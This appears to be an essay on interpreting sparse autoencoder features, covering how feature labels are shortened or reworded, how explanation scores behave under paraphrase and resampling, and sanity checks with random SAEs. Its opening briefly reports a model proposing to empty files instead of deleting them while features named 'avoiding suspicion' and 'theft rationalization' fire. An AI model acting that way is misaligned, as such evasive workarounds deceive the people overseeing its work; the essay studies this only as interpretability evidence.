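Automatic labels are often not good enough for a published diagram. Boggust and colleagues point out that even Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing circuits needed skilled people to relabel features. Published papers often leave unclear what the original labels were and how much people changed them.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to the report (system card) published with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists feature names such as "avoiding suspicion" and "theft rationalization" but doesn't mention whether Anthropic edited them for readability. In the guide's example, feature 96697, named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fires on words like "dishonest" while the model proposes emptying some files instead of deleting them.

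"Words about dishonesty" would also fit that passage, and would be less likely to make readers think the model feels guilty. One passage can't settle what a feature represents, so Anthropic may have had good reasons for the stronger name. But a reader who knows only the name can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the choice of words.

According to the guide, features for wrongdoing also make the model more likely to carry out the action at moderate strength, but make it refuse at high strength. A name such as "theft rationalization" leaves out the refusal.

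People who study attribution graphs often also merge features with related meanings into one node with a single name, because a graph with hundreds of nodes is hard to follow. The three Gemma features whose explanations mention San Francisco could easily end up in a single "San Francisco" node, although only one of them seems to be about the city.

Jiang and colleagues group features automatically after relabelling the ones that differ most in frequency between two collections of text:

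1. A language model receives a one-sentence description of each feature, with one text that activates it and one that doesn't. The prompt includes an instruction to disregard any feature whose description doesn't fit the marked tokens.
2. The model merges overlapping features into at most ten hypotheses, each worded as a statement about a response.
3. Each hypothesis keeps the ID numbers of its features, so a reader can go back to the evidence.

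Each hypothesis gets the largest frequency difference among its merged features. If three merged features were 5, 8 and 20 percentage points more common in one collection, the hypothesis would get 20, even if its wording fitted the first feature best. Jiang and colleagues therefore have a judge model check every response for the property as the hypothesis words it, and they recalculate the difference from those judgements instead of relying on the original number. This tests the new wording directly, which is rarely done for groups drawn by hand in a diagram.

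### What a shorter wording can lose

The table gives an example of each main kind of loss. The fuller wordings describe features reported by Boggust and colleagues, Lin, Neuronpedia and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. The shorter wording in the first row is also real, but the other shorter wordings are invented.

| What is lost | Fuller wording | Shorter wording | What a reader may wrongly expect |
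|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | names of famous musicians | musician | It fires on "guitarist" |
| Exact token or position | the word "one" at the start of a sentence or bullet point | one | It fires on "one" anywhere, or on other numbers |
| Context | the word "see" when it points the reader of an academic review elsewhere | see | It fires in "I see two problems" |
| A second meaning | clothing, or the name Ernest | clothing | It is silent on "Ernest" |
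| A hedge | "Unclear, but it may be a period followed by" common words or HTML characters | periods | The explainer found a clear pattern |
| Whether the feature reads or predicts a word | say 8 | 8 | It fires on the "8" itself |

How much each detail lost in shortening matters depends on how the explanation is used. Someone searching for texts about clothing may not mind a few about Ernest, but someone who suppresses the feature to change how a model writes about clothes would also affect how it uses the name.

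Shortening an explanation can remove necessary context without lowering its score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the dataset, shortening "'Tom' after 'Hello'" to "Tom" won't lower the score, so "after 'Hello'" will look unnecessary.

Hedges are easy to mistake for padding because they lengthen a label without describing the feature. Neuronpedia labels one feature "seemingly random tokens in running text" and another "gibberish/randomness". The first label fairly clearly means that the explainer found no pattern. The second could mean the same, or it could be a confident claim that the feature detects gibberish. The second feature's sample text, which includes "A rumbling, huge memory from the", is not gibberish, so it seems more likely that the explainer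 found no pattern. A hedge can also be short and hard to misread, like the label "unclear" on a third feature.

Human experts also leave hedges out of their labels. In McCann's count, 39 of the annotators' 70 notes contained a hedge that the label lacked. The note on one "plural nouns" feature reads "mainly in PPs [prepositional phrases], object position. not sure if spurious". The annotator was unsure whether the pattern was real, but the feature has the same label as a hundred others.

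The 39 cases are 56% of the features with notes but only 5% of all 722 labelled features. The true share of labels that need a hedge is probably between the two, because notes were optional and people tend to write one when a label needs qualifying. A diagram with only the labels would omit all of these qualifications, even though a person who had the evidence thought they were worth recording.

A label needs only one extra word to distinguish reading from predicting. The same experts wrote "promotes singular verbs" for some features, and Lin's method puts "say" before a predicted token. But a label that describes a prediction needs evidence that the feature affects the model's output. The explainer wrote "say 8" because "8" came next in the texts, while the feature's top logits had nothing to do with that number. The feature may still promote "8" through later layers, but only a steering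 test could show this. The label "before an 8" would have described only what the texts showed.

### Keeping several lengths

The relabelling prompt of Jiang and colleagues produces up to three versions of an explanation at once, so researchers don't have to choose one length. The first is a label, which is a concise phrase. The second is one sentence that must take the form "This document contains X" or something similar. The third is optional and has fewer than five sentences. It must make sense on its own and cover how the text before the marked tokens contributes to the meaning.

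The middle version suits their purpose of comparing and sorting whole documents, but it changes the claim to one about the document, while the feature fires on particular tokens. "This document contains questions" doesn't indicate whether the feature fires on the question mark, the first word or the whole sentence. Readers can learn this only if the label or the longer account includes it.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also has three versions, for people who need to check why a program classified a text as written by AI:

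- The terse version has at most 20 words and no punctuation or capital letters.
- The keywords are up to three words or phrases that activate the feature.
- The long version has three sentences. They cover the concept, the words that activate the feature most strongly, and those that activate it more weakly.

The user sees a card for each important feature, with the short description, its score, the feature's contribution to the verdict, and how often the feature occurred in human and AI texts. The program highlights the tokens where the feature fires. Hovering over a highlighted token shows the longer description and the keywords.

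This layout keeps the screen readable without discarding the details, and the highlighted tokens let a user compare the description with the text. But the researchers scored only the terse version. A user who opens the longer version sees the score beside it and could easily assume that it covers the extra sentences, which nobody has tested. The researchers relied on those sentences in one experiment, where they had a language model edit documents to remove a single feature and gave it all three versions to provide as much information as possible.

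The ban on punctuation makes some terse descriptions harder to read. One is "forms of the verb to be such as is was were are". Quotation marks and commas would make it clear at first glance without adding words.

### A fixed notation instead of prose

Boggust and colleagues replace free prose with semantic regexes, a notation inspired by the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. They developed it by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding an element when a pattern kept appearing. These are the main elements.

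| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol, an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme, a word in all its forms | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field, a category of meaning | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party", but not "green" in "green apple" |
| Sequence | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | A politician's title and surname |
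| Optional element | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" or "a daisy" |

A vertical bar means "or", so `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` describes a feature with two meanings. The one-word label "color" could describe any of the first three rows, but an explainer using the notation has to pick one.

The descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two prose methods in the same study. For one feature, a 17-word explanation that described "the sequence 54" as a year, time or other number often associated with events became `[:symbol 54:]`.

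To measure accuracy, the researchers described 100 features per layer from one GPT-2 SAE and two Gemma SAEs. The notation performed about as well as prose overall. In the paper's statistical tests, it was no more than 5% worse on FADE's clarity measure for all three SAEs. The same held for detection in GPT-2 and responsiveness in one of the Gemma SAEs. Averages on the remaining measures were similar, but the paper doesn't report that they passed this test. The explainer learned the notation from only a brief definition and a few examples, and it sometimes made grammatical mistakes.

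The notation also made descriptions more consistent. The researchers took five GPT-2 features per layer and described each one five times, using a different sample of its activating texts each time. The descriptions were identical in 33.6% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the shorter prose method and 0% for the longer one. This consistency helps with grouping features. For example, two Gemma features in different layers had the prose explanations "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", and both became `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

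Consistent descriptions aren't necessarily accurate, however. A notation that gives similar features the same description also makes them harder to tell apart, which is the problem McCann found with "plural nouns". And two-thirds of the time, the description still depended on the sample of texts. Some of this variation arises because the notation has no rule for whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also covers "Fruit".

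The researchers then tested whether people understood the descriptions. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features, some in prose and some in the notation. For each description, the participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss.

The notation did at least as well as prose on 9 of the 12 features. Extra details in the prose sometimes misled people. One feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its prose explanation added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly. Another participant read "hours in the 'p.m.' format" and wrote about the evening without including "p.m.",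 while everyone who saw the notation `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included it.

Prose did much better on two features because the notation was too brief. One fires on days of the week in full sentences. The notation `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose version, "days of the week indicating specific events", prompted longer phrases and stronger activations. The words about events, which might look like padding, showed people what kind of text to write.

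This is good evidence that a shorter description can help readers, but it doesn't show that the notation itself helps. The prose came from the longer method, so the study compared short notation with long prose. A short prose label such as "times followed by p.m." might have worked just as well. The researchers also chose features for which both descriptions were accurate. The participants were AI experts from the researchers' own institution, and people with less technical experience may find the brackets and colons harder to read.

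### How labels influence judgements of an explanation

A readable label can also make an explanation seem better without making it more accurate. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how much their labels contributed. They trained SAEs on models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients from 48 hours of measurements. Each feature is tied to a few measurements, such as creatinine and urine output, and to particular time windows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each feature a label of two to six words and a description of one to three sentences, based on patients for whom the feature was important.

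To explain a prediction for one patient, Claude then wrote a short text from the five most important features. For comparison, it wrote another from the 75 individual measurements that Integrated Gradients, a standard method, marked as most important. GPT-4o judged which text better identified clinical concepts instead of listing separate abnormalities. The researchers repeated this for 50 patients and varied Claude's input.

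| Version based on SAE features | Version based on measurements | SAE version preferred | Measurement version preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels and descriptions | Individual measurements | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Without labels or descriptions | Individual measurements | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Without them, but with statistics from other patients | Individual measurements | 31 | 19 | 0 |
| With labels and descriptions | Measurements grouped by organ system | 27 | 21 | 2 |
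| With labels and descriptions | Measurements that a language model had first summarised for that patient | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Removing the labels and descriptions cut the lead from 18 cases to one, even though Claude still had the same measurements, weights and time windows, so most of the advantage came from the words. Some of it may have come from the information they gave about other patients, since adding statistics such as how often a feature occurs brought the lead back to 12. With only 50 patients, chance could also explain part of these differences.

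The last row shows most clearly how much wording matters. When a language model could describe the measurements freely for each patient, its version won easily without using any SAE features. GPT-4o seems to have favored fluent clinical language wherever it came from. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any source, whether or not the explanation reflects what the predicting model did.

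Four clinicians also compared the labelled version with the one based on individual measurements. By majority vote, they preferred the labelled version on clinical concepts for 39 patients and the other for four. Each version was preferred for four patients on how accurately it conveyed the analysis behind it, with 42 ties. The labels made the explanations seem more conceptual to the clinicians, but not more faithful to the analysis. The clinicians didn't judge the versions without labels, and their agreement on individual cases was low.

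Rewording an explanation to suit its audience can also add a claim. One of these labels, "Chronic Kidney Disease with Azotemia", describes a feature that combines blood urea nitrogen, creatinine in the blood and creatinine in the urine. Clinicians will recognise the term, and four of them gave a sample of 30 labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. But doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease from problems that last for months, and the model uses two days of data. "Abnormal kidney measurements" would be a safer label, though less informative.

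There is little direct evidence on register beyond such examples. The AI-text detector's prompt includes the instruction "Don't use overly formal language", but the researchers didn't test whether this helped. The study of semantic regexes changed both format and length, and the clinical test removed the labels instead of rewriting them in a different style. A proper test would give readers the same claim about a feature in plain and technical language, then measure how well they predict the feature's activations from each version.

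## What rewording does to the score, and how to check a reworded explanation

If someone rewords an explanation after scoring it, the score may no longer apply. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much rewording changes scores, as part of a larger study of how much scores depend on researchers' choices rather than on the features. They tested paraphrases, which are meant to keep the whole meaning, and there is less evidence on shortened explanations.

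### Four changes to one procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash wrote the explanations, normally from the ten texts that activated each feature most, and also scored them. Each explanation got four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is low if unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time.

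| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub |
| Sample | Five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases of it |

The earlier experiments changed the corpus, the sample or the explainer, which also meant writing a new explanation. The last experiment changed only the wording. Gemini Flash paraphrased the explanations of 267 Pythia features and 256 Apertus features, with instructions to keep "the exact same meaning" and vary only vocabulary and sentence structure. It then scored all four versions of each explanation on the same texts.

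Detection used ten texts that activated the feature and ten random texts that did not, so one changed answer moves a feature's score by 0.05. The paper describes simulation as predicting a value for every token, but its prompt calls for one number per text. The simulation score therefore measures how well the scorer predicts the feature's activation on whole texts.

### The intraclass correlation

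If wording didn't matter, every feature would keep its score from one paraphrase to the next. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how close the scores come to this. It is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The ICC is 1 if each feature gets the same score however its explanation is worded. It is 0 if a feature's scores under different wordings vary as much as the scores of different features do.

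Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain how to estimate it from data. Suppose each feature has k scores. Let B be k times the variance of the features' average scores, and let W be the average variance of the scores within a feature. The simplest form is then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)\,W}$$

The table has two invented sets of scores for three features under two wordings.

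| Feature | Set 1, wording 1 | Set 1, wording 2 | Set 2, wording 1 | Set 2, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Rewording changes every score by 0.1 in both sets. In set 1, B is 0.247 and W is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.242/0.252, or 0.96. In set 2, W is the same but B is only 0.0017, so the ICC is −0.5. A low ICC can therefore mean either that rewording changes the scores a lot or that the features' original scores were so similar that a small change reorders them. The true ICC can't be negative. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative result a bad estimate, which can occur by chance, especially in small samples.

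Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten versions of the formula and ask researchers to specify which one they used. Van der Ben and colleagues use the simple form above for the random samples and another form for the other three changes. Following Koo and Li's guideline, they call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent.

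### Paraphrasing changed scores less than resampling

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
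| | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Sample | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |

On simulation and detection, scores were reliable across paraphrases. Average scores also changed little. For Pythia, the original explanations averaged 0.671 on detection and the paraphrases between 0.660 and 0.663. The paper's figures for overlap between rankings imply that about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores stayed in the top ten after a paraphrase, but that fewer than one did, on average, with a new sample of texts.

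Even when the ICC is good, rewording an explanation can change an individual feature's score considerably. Judging by the published ICCs and standard deviations, two wordings of the same explanation typically differed by about 0.06 on detection, or roughly one text in twenty, and by about 0.17 on simulation. Rewording a single explanation could lower its simulation score from 0.7 to 0.5 without any real loss of meaning.

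Fuzzing was unreliable under every change. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a test with such results responds to surface wording instead of meaning. But the fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. In the paraphrase experiment, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1, and if each score came from twenty judgements, guessing alone would produce about 0.11. The test may therefore have measured little besides noise. Scoring the same wording twice would have helped to distinguish the effect of wording from noise, but the experiment didn't do this. Paulo and colleagues got much higher fuzzing scores with a different setup, so these results don't rule out fuzzing in general.

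### Why a new sample matters so much

Part of the effect of resampling was a shift that all features shared. Here are the average simulation scores for the five draws:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The averages over the 239 Pythia features and 159 Apertus features range widely, and they follow the same pattern in these two unrelated models. If the program had drawn texts independently for each feature, the differences should nearly have averaged out. Perhaps each draw used the same random positions in every feature's list of texts.

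A shared shift of this kind distorts the simple form of the ICC. Liljequist and colleagues show that the formula then estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}$$

where σ_r² is the variance between features, σ_c² the variance of the shared shifts, and σ_v² the remaining noise. Large shifts can push the result below zero even if the features do differ, and Liljequist and colleagues advise against this form when shifts are present. A rough correction from the published averages and standard deviations, leaving out the shared shifts, raises the simulation ICC to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both are still poor, so the choice of texts also affected features differently.

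For one Pythia feature, Gemini Flash gave the same explanation in three of the five draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Since the wording was the same, the differences in simulation score must come from the texts or from the scorer's inconsistency. Anyone who scored the original explanation on one sample and a shortened version on another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the shortening.

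The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret. A feature that responds to medical terms may well score differently on Wikipedia than on computer code, and that difference would reflect the feature itself. But results also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. Their appendix divides the variance among the five sources of change, with shares that differ somewhat from those in the main text. There, wording accounted for 4–13% of the variance on simulation, detection and purity, but on fuzzing it accounted for 29% with Pythia and 57% with Apertus. SAE design never accounted for more than 15%. For Pythia simulation, the sample accounted for 50% and design for 2%. A difference between two papers' average scores may therefore come from the texts they used.

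### Similar wording and similar scores are both poor checks

Van der Ben and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two explanations' embeddings doesn't predict whether their scores will agree, so it isn't a reliable way to check a reworded explanation against the original. Explanations from different samples had an average similarity of 0.892 for Pythia, higher than the 0.853 for explanations from different explainers, yet scores other than fuzzing agreed far less between samples than between explainers.

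Embedding similarity can also miss a complete change of meaning. For one Apertus feature, the explanations from the four corpora were about titles and headings, the end of a phrase, the passive voice, and assembly language, but their average similarity was 0.814. The average of 0.942 for Pythia's paraphrases is fairly high by comparison, but a cutoff of 0.8 would accept nearly anything.

An unchanged score isn't enough to check a rewording either. For another Apertus feature, the explanation based on the Pile was about headings and introductory sections, and the one based on Wikipedia was about attributing statements or beliefs to someone. Both scored 0.60 on detection, each on texts from its own corpus. Two explanations can lead to the same number of correct answers but on different texts, so a check has to compare the answers one by one.

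### Paraphrasing is not shortening

In the paraphrase experiment, Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have chosen words that it would interpret in the same way as the originals. Van der Ben and colleagues partly tested this by having GPT-4o mini write the paraphrases instead. The ICC was 0.797 for simulation, 0.868 for detection, 0.328 for fuzzing and 0.459 for purity. The good results for simulation and detection therefore don't depend on using one model for both jobs, although Gemini Flash was still the only scorer.

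A more serious limit is that the paraphrases were written under an instruction to keep the exact meaning. High reliability for paraphrases suggests that simulation and detection tolerate rewording that keeps the meaning, but it doesn't show that a particular shortening is harmless. Shortening "words for a pitcher's throw in baseball" to "baseball", for example, removes part of the claim.

In one condition, the same study limited both explainers to ten words instead of one or two sentences. Simulation scores fell for Apertus but barely changed for Pythia. The paper's text reports that detection scores also fell for Apertus, but this contradicts a figure caption that describes the effect on detection as minimal.

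*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) tested the effect of explanation length on more features. Mistral-7B wrote explanations for 2,240 features from 28 SAEs under three word limits. To score an explanation, the same model used it to rank three texts, which activate the feature strongly, less strongly, and weakly or not at all. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

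| Word limit in the prompt | Actual average length | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 23 words | 57.3% |
| 30 words | 29 words | 58.9% |
| 60 words | 35 words | 60.2% |

The explainer exceeded the lowest length limit and stayed far below the highest, so the comparison is really between explanations of 23 and 35 words. The twelve extra words raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Even the shortest explanations were several times as long as a typical label, so we can infer little from this gain about how much accuracy is lost when an explanation is cut from 23 words to two.

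Neither study measured how much score a finished explanation typically loses when someone cuts it to a label. In both, the explainer wrote a new explanation for each length, so it could look at the evidence again and choose what to include. A person or program that shortens a finished explanation usually has only the explanation itself, and may cut the words that matter most. New short explanations can also go wrong in ways that shortened ones don't, for instance by describing a different pattern.

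### A worked comparison

The invented baseball feature can show how to test a shortened explanation. The original explanation is "words for a pitcher's throw in baseball", and the shortened one is the label "baseball". In the earlier detection example, the scorer used the original to find nine of ten activating texts and picked none of the ten random silent ones. Suppose that with the label it finds all ten activating texts and again makes no wrong picks.

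Suppose we now replace the random silent texts with near misses, here baseball texts that don't mention a pitch. Given the original explanation, the scorer wrongly picks one of them, a text about a pitcher's salary. Given the label, it wrongly picks nine and rejects only one, which mentions the sport in passing.

| Silent texts | Explanation | Activating texts found | Silent texts wrongly picked | Accuracy |
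|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random | Original | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.95 |
| | "baseball" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 near misses | Original | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 |
| | "baseball" | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.55 |

With so few texts, some of the label's lower score on near misses could be luck. Because both versions face the same texts, we can compare them on only the texts where they disagree. If the text about the pitcher's salary is among the nine that the label gets wrong, the two versions disagree on nine texts. The original is right on eight near misses, and the label is right on the one activating text that the original missed.

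If neither version were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{9}{0} + \binom{9}{1}}{2^9} = \frac{20}{512} \approx 0.04$$

This is fairly good evidence that the label is worse on this set, but it depends on the assumption about the shared mistake. If the text about the salary were instead the one near miss that the label gets right, the accuracies would still be 0.90 and 0.55, but the split would be 9 to 2 and p would be about 0.07. Researchers therefore need to keep the answer for each text, because the totals alone don't determine p.

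On the random texts, the versions differ only once, in favour of the label. The label's lead of 0.05 there comes from that one difference, so it is no evidence that the label is better.

### A procedure for checking a reworded explanation

The closest published guidance is a checklist from van der Ben and colleagues. They ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose the activating texts, the number of random draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist has no entry for the scorer or for changes to the wording after scoring. The steps below are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections, not an established standard.

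1. **List what the rewording removes or adds.** For "baseball", this is the restriction to pitches. For other labels it may be a position in the sentence, a second meaning or a hedge.
2. **Collect texts that neither the explainer nor the rewording model has seen.** Include activating texts from the whole range of strength, random silent texts, and near misses that fit one version but not the other. Run the model on all of them to record the real activations.
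3. **Score both versions on exactly the same texts.** Use a different model from the one that did the rewording, and don't show it both versions at once. Score the original twice, to find out how much the scorer disagrees with itself.
4. **Compare the answers text by text,** separately for random texts and near misses.
5. **Accept the rewording only if any loss is within a tolerance chosen beforehand.**
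6. **Keep the original beside the rewrite,** with a separate score for each.

Near misses matter most because only texts on which the two versions lead to different predictions can reveal a loss.

Using a different scorer is a sensible precaution, but two models won't agree perfectly on a score. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 as the scorer, the two sets of scores correlated above 0.81 for every SAE method they compared. They also had three people repeat the task for a sample of 30 features. GPT-5 mini's answers matched the human answers 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74.

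The size of a difference in scores can depend heavily on which models write and score the explanations. Zhang and Wang compared the features that account for most of an SAE's activation with the rest, using two explainers and two scorers in every combination. The first group scored lower on average in all four combinations, but the gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 percentage points. A second scorer is therefore more useful for confirming that a rewording reduced an explanation's quality than for measuring by how much.

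The choice of test should depend on what the rewording changed. Detection is suitable when the rewording dropped a restriction on context, such as the one to pitches. It may miss a change in what the explanation says about which words activate the feature more strongly. Zhang and Wang demonstrated this with 80 synthetic features. Each had a correct explanation and one that named the same activating texts but swapped strong and moderate activation. The ranking task scored the correct version higher for all 80 features, and a test based on predicting activation strength did so for 67. Tests with only yes-or-no answers, including a version of fuzzing, each did so for at most 22.

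For a label that describes what the model will write next, none of these tests is suitable, and the check needs steering.

The tolerance can't be smaller than the test can measure. With 20 texts, one changed answer already moves accuracy by 0.05, and harmless paraphrases often moved detection scores by that much. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two versions are equally good, either, because a small test will miss most losses. It is better to estimate the largest loss that the data still allow. Let b be the number of texts that only the original gets right, c the number that only the rewrite gets right, and n the number of texts. An approximate upper limit on the loss, with 95% confidence, is

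$$\frac{b - c}{n} + \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the versions disagree on a tenth of the texts, equally often in each direction, so the measured loss is zero. With 20 texts, the limit is about 0.12, which is too high to confirm that the loss is within a tolerance of 0.05. With 200 texts, the limit is about 0.04, so the rewrite passes. In the baseball example, the measured loss on near misses is 0.35, which is enough to reject the label at that tolerance without a larger test.

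Checking reworded explanations takes little extra compute for a few important features. The paraphrase experiment on Pythia took 4,165 calls to a language model for 267 features, or about 16 per feature for four wordings and four kinds of score. For millions of labels, it would make more sense to check a random sample and estimate how often the shortening method goes wrong. Features that appear in a published diagram, or that someone plans to steer, are worth checking individually.

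A rewrite may also score higher than the original. If it scored best of several rewrites, it needs another test on fresh texts.

When a label fails, a slightly longer one may be enough. "Baseball pitches" adds one word to "baseball" and restores the restriction that the near misses tested. The new label would still need its own score, because a scorer could take "pitches" to mean playing fields or sales talk if "baseball" were missing or easy to overlook.

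## What a high score does not show

Even if researchers carefully score an explanation in the exact wording that readers will see, the score measures only how well a scorer can predict the feature's activations on the test texts. Researchers often use it to support the stronger claims that the explanation is right, that the feature is meaningful, or that the SAE is good.

If a feature fired on every comma and nothing else, the explanation "commas" would be right and would score close to 1. But anyone could build such a feature from the input tokens alone, so the score is no evidence that the model learned it or uses it. An SAE made up entirely of features for single words and punctuation marks would have a very high average score and still miss everything the model works out from context.

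| Claim | How it can be false when the score is high | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is right | It is too broad, and the test contains no near misses | Near misses and newly written texts |
| The feature is meaningful | It follows a simple pattern in the text that the model may not use | Comparison with random features, and steering |
| The SAE is good | The average leaves out concepts that the SAE missed and exceptions in the features it found | Direct measures of those faults, over several training runs |

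### SAEs with random parts

If a high score showed that an SAE had learned something meaningful, an SAE with random parts should score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature keeps a random decoder direction, and only the encoder learns.
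- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The explanation score was based on 200 features sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o mini explained each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. It then used the explanation to judge whether each of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of them did and half were random texts that did not, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the one with the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. Explanations of features in the partly random SAEs included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The SAE with the frozen encoder did much worse, with only about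 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The researchers also used three measures that don't involve explanations. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the model's activity that the SAE reconstructs. Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

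| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the two match is too strong. But the margins were often small, and an SAE with random parts should not come so close on a test of meaningful learning.

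The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). According to the paper, the chance that a given concept's direction lies within the permitted range of any feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment with most concepts, but not partial alignment.

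More importantly, both versions with a restricted decoder have a trained encoder, which determines when a feature fires. An explanation of what activates a feature describes what the encoder responds to, so it can be accurate even if the decoder direction is random. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairer test of whether random features can be explained, and most of its features could not be explained.

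### What the score can and can't detect

An experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) more cleanly separates when a feature fires from what effect it has. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so each feature fired on the same texts as before but had another feature's direction. The automated score from SAEBench was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle, but the editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 because the features no longer had the right effects.

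Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted so that about as many features were active on each token. Its automated score was 0.694, no better than the 0.71 or so for answering "silent" every time, so the explanations of the random features seem not to have helped the scorer. The automated score can therefore be used to tell whether the encoder has learned something, but not whether the decoder has.

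Some features are explainable without any learning. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs produce features even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. A random model still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "stop", and "the word 'stop'" would explain it accurately. The frozen encoder's better features may arise in a similar way, since some of its tens of thousands of random features are likely to match a recognisable group of words.

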